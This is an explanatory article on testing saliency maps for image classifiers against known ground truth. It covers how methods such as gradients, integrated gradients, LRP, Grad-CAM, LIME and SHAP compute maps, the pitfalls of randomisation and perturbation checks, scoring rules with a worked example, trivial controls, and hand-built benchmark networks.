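# Testing saliency maps against known ground truth

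## What a saliency map claims and why checking it needs a known answer

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, say "wolf" and "husky". The class with the highest score is its answer. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (the weights) set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a photograph was classified as a wolf. A saliency map is an attempt to explain such a result by scoring how much each pixel mattered to the classifier's output. The scores form a grid the size of the image, which people usually view as a heatmap laid over the photograph. An algorithm that produces such maps is called a saliency method.

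Dozens of these methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is harmless because the methods define "mattered" differently, but some may be error. To find the errors, researchers build cases with a known answer, called the ground truth, which establishes what a correct map should show independently of any saliency method.

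In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. Snow is a shortcut here, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what the label describes. When this classifier misclassifies a husky in snow as a wolf, the correct map highlights the snow rather than the dog.

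Ribeiro and colleagues then showed 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions, first without maps and then with them. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. A good map can therefore help people recognize a bad classifier, but the students had no way to check whether the maps were right. If the method had outlined the dog instead, they would presumably have trusted the classifier more than before.

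### How the methods compute a map

The oldest approach for deep networks uses the gradient, the rate at which a class score changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so that the size of a weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image x a linear function approximates its score S, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of S. The map is therefore

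M(x) = |∂S/∂x|,

taking the largest value across the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute it.

Sensitivity to a tiny change differs from contribution, though. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example using the ReLU, the standard network unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, entirely because of x. But f is flat beyond x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and x gets no credit. This is usually called saturation.

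Gradient maps also look noisy. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, adds random noise to n copies of the image and averages their maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise).

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which makes saliency maps cleaner by altering the backward pass. An ordinary gradient stops at any ReLU that was off for the input image. Guided backpropagation also sets negative gradient values to zero at every ReLU, so only chains of positive influence reach the pixels. The maps are crisp and often look like line drawings of the object.

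Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, often solid black, to the real image:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The values sum exactly to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness, but they depend on the baseline. For the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit equally, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂. Each result is correct relative to its baseline. With a black baseline, the first factor in the formula is also zero for every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background gets no credit, however much the classifier depends on it.

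Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts at the output instead and shares the score out backwards, one layer at a time. If zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer (its activation times the connecting weight), the basic rule gives unit i the relevance

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules for passing relevance down through a network to the pixels. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what it received from them, and the total stays the same at every layer. Other versions add a small constant to the denominator of that proportion for stability, or give more weight to positive contributions.

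Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) computes its map at the last convolutional layer of an image network rather than at the pixels. That layer holds a stack of small grids, the feature maps Aₖ, each of which responds to some learned pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight aₖ, and then computes ReLU(Σₖ aₖAₖ). The result has only the resolution of that layer. In ResNet-50, a common network, a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels is reduced to a 7 × 7 grid at that layer, so each cell stands for a block 32 pixels wide. Software then enlarges the grid by interpolation, which produces the smooth blobs in published Grad-CAM images. Several variants try to improve on this method. Grad-CAM++ changes the weights to handle several objects of one class. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025) describes LayerCAM as combining the last layer with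 earlier, finer ones. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by a guided-backpropagation map to recover detail.

All of these need access to the inside of the network, whereas removal methods need only its output. The simplest removal method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. It covers the image one patch at a time and records how far the score falls for each. RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the score the classifier gave the partly hidden image. A pixel is bright if scores tended to be high when it was visible.

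LIME, the method behind the wolf experiment, first cuts the photograph into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It greys out random subsets of them, collects the classifier's outputs, and fits a linear model to those outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The coefficients of the linear model are the map. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Imagine revealing the pieces of the image one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of a piece is the change in score when it appears, averaged over all possible orders:

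φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over all sets T of the other pieces and v(T) is the score with only T visible. An exact calculation needs 2ᵈ such scores for d pieces, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above 20, so practical versions estimate the values from a sample.

Every removal method must replace the hidden pixels with something, such as grey, black, a blur or a piece of another picture. The map depends on that choice, much as integrated gradients depend on the baseline.

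### Why looking at a map cannot validate it

Any saliency map amounts to a factual claim that the classifier relied on the highlighted pixels for a given output. Suppose someone who knows nothing of the wolf classifier's history sees a map that highlights the snow. They can't tell from the map whether the classifier relied on the snow, or relied on the animal and the method got it wrong. A map that highlights the animal leaves the same doubt, and is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to check. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they turned to mathematical axioms because they could think of no empirical evaluation that separated a misbehaving classifier from a misbehaving method, or either of them from side effects of altering the image. Axioms rule out some methods but don't establish which pixels a given network relies on.

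In practice, people judged maps by eye, as Smilkov and colleagues openly acknowledged doing. With no ground truth available, they followed earlier work and checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, and they chose SmoothGrad's noise level by how the results looked. By that standard, if a classifier relied on the snow behind a husky, a method that correctly highlighted the snow would be judged worse than one that wrongly highlighted the husky.

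Plausibility is how well a saliency map agrees with what a person would expect to see highlighted, while fidelity is how well it agrees with what the classifier actually used. The online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes them by where the ground truth comes from. If the process that generated the data fixes a single possible reason for each label, comparing a map with that reason can test fidelity. If the ground truth comes from human judgement, such as outlines that annotators drew around objects, the comparison tests plausibility.

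It is easy to confuse where an object is with which parts of the image a classifier uses, because the two often coincide. A classifier that recognises dogs well probably does use the pixels that show the dog. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in a 2013 contest for locating objects and got an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on object locations. That was a respectable result for a method without location labels, but it is hard to interpret as evidence about whether the maps show what the network used, because if the network relied on the background, a faithful map would have raised the error.

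### Two substitutes for a known answer

Ground truth is expensive to arrange, and much of the literature gets by without it. One way is a perturbation score, which measures how the output changes when somebody removes or keeps the highlighted pixels. Rank the regions of the image by their saliency, destroy them from the top down, and write x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k steps. A common version, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average drop

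AOPC = (1/L) Σₖ [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)],

with k running from 1 to L. A good map should make the score collapse early. Deletion and insertion scores work on the same principle: one averages the output as important pixels disappear, and the other averages it as they return to an empty image.

If blanking the snow lowers the "wolf" score and blanking the dog doesn't change it, then the output depends on the snow, at least under that kind of blanking. But a photograph with a grey slab across it is unlike anything in the network's training data, and, as Sundararajan and colleagues point out, the score may fall for that reason alone. The test could also miss a real dependence. The wolf classifier responds to light backgrounds, so someone who replaced the snow with plain white might see no drop and conclude that snow did not matter. Retraining the network on the blanked images solves the first problem,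 but the score then describes a different network from the one that made the map.

Removing a clue can also mislead when another clue is enough for the answer, because nothing changes even if the classifier used both. And since nobody knows what a perfect map would score, the scores can only rank methods against each other. But studies on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is the most faithful.

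The other substitute damages the classifier instead of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argued that a map which explains what a network has learned ought to change when that learning is destroyed. In their first test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and measured how similar the new maps were to the original. In their second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

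Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed a good deal as the network's layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised. Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its values scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the shape of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a classifier or training data. Its output looked strikingly like guided backpropagation's. Guided backpropagation made some of the most attractive maps available, so this finding casts serious doubt on judging maps by eye.

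A failure may prove less than it seemed to in 2018. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits on an empty background, the digit is the only thing a map could reasonably highlight. A random network may also respond to the digit, so its map can match the trained network's even if the method is sound. They built a task in which half the images were missing their bottom half and the classifier had to identify them. Guided backpropagation had failed on the original task, but on this one its maps of ordinary digits differed clearly between the classifier and a random network.

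*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raised two further problems. First, the similarity measure depends on how far two maps vary together. Two maps of pure random noise do not, so noise gets a near-perfect result despite containing no information, and noisy gradients benefit in the same way. Second, randomising from the top leaves lower layers unchanged, so some similarity between the maps before and after is correct. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no higher layer can recover it, and a faithful map must leave the lake dark both times. In the paper's experiments, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did badly on randomisation but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on an occlusion-based score.

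My reading of this exchange would be too strong if it dismissed the test, which still catches methods that ignore the classifier altogether.

A failure is a warning that calls for a second look at the task, and a pass is weak evidence because noise also passes. Neither result shows whether the map highlights the right area. Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues (2023) observe in *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms* that a map can depend on the network and still highlight the wrong one.

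Both substitutes are still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation measures, lists the randomisation test as a measure of fidelity. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies both randomisation and deletion to a weather-forecasting network. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the shortcomings of the randomisation test but still runs it as a complementary check. After the last three layers of a network were given new random weights, one LRP variant produced maps whose rank correlation with the originals was about 1.00. Without knowing the correct map, we can't tell whether the variant ignores those layers or faithfully shows what the intact layers below respond to.

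### What a test with a known answer has to secure

Drawing a box around something is not enough to establish the correct saliency map. A ground-truth test depends on three conditions, and if any of them fails, a low score may be due to the test rather than the map.

The first link is the feature's location, which researchers usually record as a mask, a grid marking the pixels a correct map should highlight. The mask is exact when they pasted the object in themselves. But some evidence has no obvious location. In the task with the half-deleted digits, the sign of damage is missing content, so it is debatable which pixels a map should mark.

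Next, the feature has to be the only clue in the picture that determines the label. For their own tests, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues require that one region decides the class and that no hidden relation connects the background to it. The 20 wolf photographs would not meet that condition on their own, because pictures taken in snow may also share a kind of light or a type of landscape, and a classifier could learn any of these.

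The last link, that this particular classifier uses the feature, is the one researchers most often assume. According to DFKI, researchers making comparisons with ground truth generally take accurate predictions as a sign that the classifier relies on the intended reason. This inference is sound only as far as the second link holds. A classifier that is nearly always right must be using the feature if no other feature predicts the label, but if two features each predict it, accuracy can't show which one the classifier uses.

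Yona and Greenfeld designed a task in which a network's high accuracy shows which object it relied on. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit, each to 99% accuracy. Neither network could do so well by relying on the wrong object, so the same image has a different correct saliency map for each network. In their version with photographs, each input pairs two pictures, only one of which determines the label. The network reached about 77% accuracy on this task, which is weaker evidence that it relied on the right picture.

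Ribeiro and colleagues checked what their classifier used by observing its predictions on 60 new photographs, in which the animal and the background could vary independently. The classifier responded to snow "or light background at the bottom", so a mask around all the snow in a picture might cover more than the classifier used. Similarly, a network can tell a rectangle from a circle by a single corner. A faithful map would mark that corner, and scoring it against a mask of the whole rectangle would count the rest as missed.

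## How a saliency map is scored against a known answer

Even when everyone accepts the mask, researchers need a rule for scoring a map against it. Several rules are in use, and two of them can rank the same methods in opposite orders.

A small example shows the differences. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, the mask covers 10 of them, and the map's values add up to 100. The brightest pixel has value 32 and lies outside the mask. Next come six mask pixels at 8 each, three pixels outside the mask at 4 each, and the last four mask pixels at 2 each. All other pixels are zero. In the formulas below, Mᵢ is the map's value at pixel i, N is the number of pixels in the image, G is the mask, and p is the number of pixels in the mask.

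### The main rules

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which uses only the brightest pixel of each map. If that pixel lies on the object, the map scores a hit, and otherwise a miss:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses).

The example map counts as a miss. A method can do well here without covering the whole object, which is sensible if the classifier relied on only part of it. But the other 99 pixels don't affect the result.

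The pointing game also has a problem when several pixels tie for brightest. *Quantus*, a software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies in the mask. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that LIME and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that works from samples) give one value to a whole superpixel, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie. The paper therefore also computes the chance that a pixel drawn at random from the tied ones lies in the mask. If a fifth of the brightest superpixel lies in the mask, the score is 0.2 instead of 1. Maps containing only zeros and ones have a similar problem, which *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) addressed by adding up maps of several sizes and blurring the total.

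Rank accuracy uses more of the map. Let T be the p brightest pixels, as many as there are in the mask. Then

rank accuracy = |T ∩ G| / p.

Six of the ten brightest pixels in the example are in the mask, so the score is 0.6. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed this rule for a benchmark of computer-generated scenes, and Szczepankiewicz and colleagues use the same formula under the name m_GT. Arras and colleagues also proposed mass accuracy, the share of all the relevance in the map that falls inside the mask:

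mass accuracy = Σ_{i in G} Mᵢ / Σᵢ Mᵢ.

This gives 56/100 = 0.56. The two scores are close here, but outliers affect them differently. If the stray bright pixel had a value of 132 instead of 32, mass accuracy would fall to 0.28 and rank accuracy would not change.

Intersection over union (IoU) first applies a threshold to the map, which leaves a region B, and then measures the overlap:

IoU = |B ∩ G| / |B ∪ G|.

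With a threshold at half the maximum, only the stray pixel remains and the example scores 0. At a fifth of the maximum, the six brighter mask pixels also remain and the score is 6/11, or 0.55. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with electrical signals rather than images, avoids choosing a threshold by keeping exactly p points, the number in the true region. If n of them fall in the mask, IoU is n/(2p − n), which is 6/14, or 0.43, in this example. For a single image, this IoU is rank accuracy on a different scale.

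Average precision needs no threshold. Go down the pixels from brightest to dimmest and, at each mask pixel, note what fraction of the pixels so far were in the mask. The score is the mean of those fractions:

AP = (1/p) Σ_{i in G} (mask pixels ranked no lower than i) / (rank of i).

In the example, the fractions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7, 7/11, 8/12, 9/13 and 10/14, and their mean is 0.71.

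Cosine similarity treats the map and the mask as two long lists of numbers, with Gᵢ equal to 1 inside the mask and 0 outside:

cosine = Σᵢ MᵢGᵢ / (√Σᵢ Mᵢ² × √Σᵢ Gᵢ²).

Correlation is the same calculation after subtracting the mean from each list. The example scores 0.46 and 0.41.

None of these rules depends on how far a misplaced pixel is from the mask. The stray pixel could be right beside the object or in the far corner and every score would be the same. Earth mover's distance does take this into account. It scales the map and the mask so that each sums to 1, treats them as two heaps of earth, and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other:

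EMD = min Σᵢⱼ fᵢⱼdᵢⱼ,

where fᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. In the example, 0.44 of the total has to move. If it travels 2 pixels on average the distance is 0.88, and if it travels 7 the distance is 3.08, with lower being better. A simpler relative is the similarity score, or SIM, which *Object Affordance Recognition and Grounding via Multi-scale Cross-modal Representation Learning* (2025) defines as Σᵢ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ), where P and Q are the two scaled maps. It equals the amount that can stay where it is, here 0.56.

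| Rule | Example map | Stray pixel at 132 | Random map, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| IoU, ten brightest pixels | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Average precision | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Correlation | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0 |
| SIM | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

The rules also differ in how they score a map that marks only part of the mask, such as the one corner that a network needs to tell a rectangle from a circle. A map that puts all its relevance on a single mask pixel gets full marks in the pointing game and on mass accuracy, but only 0.32 on cosine similarity. Arras and colleagues argue that neither of their rules requires a map to match the outline of the object. I think that is true only of mass accuracy, because the single-pixel map has an expected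 rank accuracy of about 0.18 if ties among its 99 zero-valued pixels are broken at random.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, which version of their method did better depended on the test. They compared a plain version with a contrastive one, which subtracts the evidence against a class and tends to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. With the same type of network, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on one set of photographs, against 79.3% for the plain version. On another set, where the task was to draw a box around the main object, the contrastive version had an error rate of 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain version.

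### Chance level and the size of the mask

A rank accuracy of 0.6 means little without the chance level. A random map puts on average a fraction p/N of its brightest pixels in the mask, which is 0.1 in the example. If the mask covered 40 of the 100 pixels, the chance level would be 0.4, and a score of 0.6 would be much less impressive. One simple correction is

(score − chance level) / (1 − chance level),

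which gives 0.56 for the small mask and 0.33 for the large one. The pointing game and mass accuracy have the same chance level of p/N, so raw scores from datasets with different object sizes are not comparable under any of the three. Correlation has a chance level of zero whatever the size of the mask.

The correction doesn't remove every effect of size. When Arras and colleagues kept only objects of at least 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, while LRP's rose from 0.72 to 0.73. The larger objects were also easier for the network, since the selection excluded small objects and was meant to exclude partly hidden ones. Still, a shift in chance level common to all methods can't explain such different gains. Grad-CAM may have gained more because its coarse blobs fit large objects better.

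Object size also affects scores within a single image. *Towards Size-invariant Salient Object Detection* (2025) proves that when an image contains several objects, the larger ones dominate the mean absolute error and the F-measure (which combines precision and recall). These are two common scores in a neighbouring field, where networks learn to outline eye-catching objects. Rank accuracy has the same weakness. A map that perfectly covers a 30-pixel object and misses a 10-pixel one still scores at least 0.75.

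### What happens to a map before scoring

Many maps contain negative values, which mark pixels that counted against the class. Mass accuracy isn't meaningful with these left in, because they cancel positive values in the total. Suppose the values inside the mask are all positive and sum to 5, while those outside are all negative and sum to −5, so the total is zero. Dropping the negatives gives a perfect score of 1, while taking absolute values gives 0.5. Dropping them is right if the mask marks evidence for the class, but taking absolute values is right if it marks everything the classifier used. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) keeps both kinds of evidence and combines them in a measure called Dual-Polarity Precision.

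Sometimes the whole map has the wrong sign. Eigen-CAM and Eigen Grad-CAM build their maps from the first principal component, the main pattern of variation in a network's feature maps. A principal component has no natural sign, because a pattern and its negative fit the data equally well. Szczepankiewicz and colleagues noticed that both methods sometimes produced the negative of the correct map, and suggested this as a reason why they scored only 0.22 and 0.24 on one network, against 0.61 and 0.63 on another. A perfectly inverted map scores 0 on rank accuracy, worse than random noise, even though it contains all the information about where the object is. It would still mislead anyone who looked at it, but the fault is easy to fix. Averaging can hide the problem. If half of a method's maps score 0.9 and the other half are inverted and score 0, the average is a mediocre 0.45.

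Colour images add another choice, because many methods give each pixel three values, one per channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them. Taking the largest absolute value worked best for rank accuracy, and adding the squares worked best for mass accuracy. Squaring a map keeps its pixels in the same order but widens the gaps between them. In the 100-pixel example, squaring would cut mass accuracy from 0.56 to 0.27, because the brightest pixel is outside the mask. Without that pixel, squaring would raise mass accuracy from 0.82 to 0.89.

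They reported the best combination and settings for each method, chosen on the same data as the final scores. This shows the best a method can do, but someone with a new photograph and no mask can't choose settings that way. *Playing the Network Backward* selects settings on 50 images and tests them on 565 others, which is fairer. Even so, on one network it chose from 672 configurations for its own main method and had only one for KernelSHAP.

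Coarse maps can only reach a limited mass accuracy on small objects. If one Grad-CAM cell covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels and the object is 16 × 16, a map that highlights exactly the right cell has a mass accuracy of 0.25. Enlarging the map smoothly changes this score without adding any information. In the pointing game, Zhang and colleagues allowed for coarse maps by adding a 15-pixel margin around each object. But in an image 224 pixels wide and high, the margin turns a 20-pixel square into a 50-pixel one, which raises the chance level from 0.8% to 5%. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the noisy pixel-level maps slightly, which improved those maps' scores.

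Multiplying a map by a constant affects none of these scores, but adding a constant can change them. If every pixel in the example gained 1, mass accuracy would drop from 0.56 to 0.33, while rank accuracy would stay at 0.6. Software has the same effect when it rescales a map with negative values to fit between 0 and 1, because pixels with no relevance turn grey. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, blanking out the dim background of one map to make it easier to read. Its mass accuracy rose from 0.278 to 0.476, but its average precision fell from 0.486 to 0.434.

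Finally, some maps are empty. Arras and colleagues excluded images where Grad-CAM returned only zeros. In one test by Kuturin and colleagues, RISE had the highest pointing game score of any method, 0.800, but only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive relevance. They did not rank the methods by that score, and they also published a stricter one that counts every empty map as zero.

### Trivial controls

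Random noise is a weak baseline. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map that always highlights the centre will often be right, even though it uses no classifier. Zhang and colleagues included this control in the pointing game, and it scored 69.5% on one standard set of photographs. LRP scored slightly lower, at 68.1%, on one of their networks, but would have looked successful if compared only with random noise.

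An edge map is another useful control, because it picks out an object's outline against a smooth background. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), a benchmark of synthetic images, found that simple edge filters could outperform saliency methods when the object's position varied between images, so that a central blob was of little help. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tested a newer method on the same benchmark. The method clearly beat all its rivals in two scenarios, but two edge filters matched or beat it in a third.

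Kuturin and colleagues tested whether saliency maps for a detector of AI-generated images highlighted the one region that an AI tool had edited in each of 200 photographs. They compared the maps with three controls: random noise, a central blob and an edge map. Measured by average precision, random noise scored 0.170, the edge map 0.380 and the central blob 0.462. The occlusion method scored 0.256, and the best method scored 0.466, no real advantage over the blob. In the pointing game, the edge map scored 0.650 and beat every method that gave a usable map for all the photographs. On mass accuracy, however, occlusion scored higher than the edge map, 0.287 to 0.252.

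The strongest control depends on both the score and the images. The blob scored 0.290 on small edits and 0.925 on the eight largest, where the best method scored 0.743. A study should therefore run several controls and compare each method with the best of them. Kuturin and colleagues accept a method only if the 95% confidence interval for its average per-image advantage over the best control is entirely above zero.

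Falling short of this bar doesn't prove that a method is bad. If the deciding region is in the middle of nearly every image, a perfectly faithful map will look much like a central blob, and the dataset can't be used to distinguish them. Passing doesn't prove that a method is faithful either, since it could combine edges and position in a way that no single control does.

### Four kinds of known answer

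All the examples so far use a mask, which gives only a location. Masks of this kind are by far the most common ground truth. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed 16 image benchmarks and found that 12 provide only a location. The pointing game, rank accuracy, mass accuracy, IoU and average precision suit these masks. Cosine similarity, SIM and earth mover's distance are less suitable, because they score a map as if every pixel in the mask mattered equally, which researchers seldom know to be true.

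A second kind of known answer is a ranking, where one region should matter more than another, or the same region should matter more to one network than to another. One benchmark in the review pastes objects into scenes, then trains one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The score is the relevance in the object's region for the first network minus that for the second, and it should be positive. This doesn't require knowing the correct amount of relevance for either network.

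Ground truth can also specify whether a feature's attribution should be positive or negative. In another benchmark, a network decides whether a circle or a square has the larger area, so the circle should count for one class and the square against it. Researchers must not drop the negative values or take absolute values, because either step removes the signs they want to check. Correlation is a reasonable score because it takes the signs into account.

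The most detailed kind of known answer gives an exact value for each pixel or part. Suppose two objects of equal size contribute 3 and 1 to the output, but a map gives them 1 and 3. Mass accuracy is a perfect 1 because all the relevance is on the two objects, but SIM is only 0.5, and earth mover's distance would also show the error. A map that gives the objects 30 and 10 would still score perfectly on SIM and earth mover's distance, because both rescale the maps to the same total. To check the size of the values, researchers need a measure like the mean absolute error, (1/N) Σᵢ |Mᵢ − Gᵢ|, where Gᵢ is now the correct value.

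Exact values also require a definition of importance, and saliency methods don't share one. One benchmark in the review defines the importance of a part as the change in the network's output when researchers remove that part from the image. Occlusion computes almost the same quantity, so it has an advantage on that benchmark over a gradient method, which measures the output's response to a tiny change in the image.

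## Tests with classifiers whose rule is written by hand

Researchers know what a classifier relies on if they write its rule themselves. A neural network is a chain of additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so a patient researcher can set its weights by hand to carry out a particular rule, such as counting orange pixels. The network is never trained, so it can't learn a shortcut instead.

### Why high accuracy is not enough

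Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) present the fullest version of this design in *AttributionLab*. They distrust benchmarks that train a network on synthetic images and treat its high accuracy as proof that it uses the intended feature. Their reason is that many models can be equally accurate while using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

To show that this can happen, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge. The other had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, and it still did so when given only the edge objects. When given only the central objects, it classified just one correctly. They concluded that the network had not used the centre at all, so a mask covering both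 objects would have penalised a correct map.

The evidence for "completely" is weak, since a network that used the centre a little could also get one of two images wrong. Training on two images also leaves far more room for shortcuts than training on the thousands in a normal benchmark. But the experiment shows that a network can reach perfect accuracy without using the whole mask.

Many benchmarks still rely on accuracy to infer which features a network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and takes a test accuracy of about 99% as a sign that the networks rely on the shape and not the background. This is a reasonable inference, but the accuracy doesn't show which part of the shape the networks use.

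### A network that counts colours

In the main AttributionLab task, each image has a dark grey background with the colour value (20, 20, 20) and four triangular, square or circular patches. Each patch has its own colour, but about half its pixels, chosen at random, keep the background colour. The network has to output the colour with the most pixels.

Its basic building block is a unit that checks whether a whole number x is greater than i:

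Gᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)).

This equals 1 if x is above i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting one such unit from another gives a unit that responds to a single number N:

E_N(x) = ReLU(G_{N−1}(x) − G_N(x)).

With N = 5, an input of 4 gives 0 − 0 = 0, an input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, and an input of 6 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A colour consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the detector for the colour (R, G, B) is

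C(r, g, b) = ReLU(E_R(r) + E_G(g) + E_B(b) − 2),

which equals 1 only if all three match. Convolutional layers then add up the detections for each colour. Zhang, Li and colleagues gave these layers partly random weights and chose the rest so that the totals still came out right, because a trained network would hardly ever have uniform weights. A last step turns the four totals into probabilities, so adding pixels of one colour makes the other colours less likely.

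The correct map therefore assigns 1 to pixels of the winning colour, −1 to pixels of the other three colours, and 0 to the background. Every coloured pixel changes its total by the same amount, so the network can't be relying on a corner of a patch.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also deliberately made their network respond erratically to unknown colours, because trained networks often behave this way on inputs unlike their training data. They added channels that switch on for any colour other than the four targets and the background, and connected them at random to the layers that do the counting.

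### Which methods failed

A method fails the AttributionLab test if its F1 score is below 0.5. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing differences from a baseline back through the layers, passed when the signs were ignored but failed on positive pixels alone and on negative pixels alone. It found the right places but often gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs.

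LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into superpixels, because more sampling cannot fix a superpixel that mixes colours. LIME failed with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, a common segmentation method. It passed with Quickshift, another common method, but not at a stricter threshold of 0.6. With Segment Anything, a large neural network for outlining objects, it passed at both thresholds.

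Integrated gradients and occlusion both failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20). The two colours look almost the same to a person, but black is an unknown colour to this network and activates the random channels. With the black baseline, integrated gradients gave random positive and negative values to the background. Someone explaining a classifier of photographs has no true background colour to use, and would have no way to notice the problem.

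Zhang, Li and colleagues tested three methods that mark only positive evidence: Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation (which searches for a region that preserves the output) and information bottleneck attribution (which adds noise to a middle layer to find which information the network does not need). All three did fairly well. They passed on the positive pixels, but against a ground truth blurred to allow for their coarse maps, and extremal perturbation also included many irrelevant pixels.

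In a second task, the network counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. Black is both the true background and the usual baseline. LRP, DeepSHAP and integrated gradients were nearly perfect here, which suggests that much of the trouble in the colour task came from the baseline and the mixture of signs.

The colour network was also used to check perturbation scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues ranked eight methods by agreement with the ground truth, and again by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the total saliency of the removed pixels. They report rank correlations with the ground truth of 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 respectively for the network with the built-in fault, and 0.42, 0.61 and 0.81 without it. The rankings in their appendix give different correlations: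 −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the fault, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without it.

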